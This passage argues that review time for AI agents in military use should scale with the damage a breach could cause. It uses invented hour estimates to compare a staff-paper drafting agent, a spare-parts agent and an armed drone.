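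How long a review should take depends on how much damage it might prevent. Suppose an agent saves 1,000 staff hours a month, and an extra month of testing would cut the chance of a serious breach from 2% to 1%. If a breach would take 100,000 hours to repair, the testing saves 1,000 hours on average, which equals the hours lost to the delay. For a drafting agent whose worst breach would take 10,000 hours to repair, the testing saves only 100 hours, so the force should probably deploy the agent and keep monitoring it. For an agent that controls an air force's spare parts, a breach might take a million hours to repair, and the testing would save 10,000.

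These numbers are invented, and officials will rarely know the real ones. But officials can at least find out which actions the system can take and whether anyone can reverse them. A 30-day target for new models seems workable when the models draft staff papers. An armed drone that will lose contact after launch should not get a new model until testers have tried it against decoys and lost links, even if that takes longer than 30 days.
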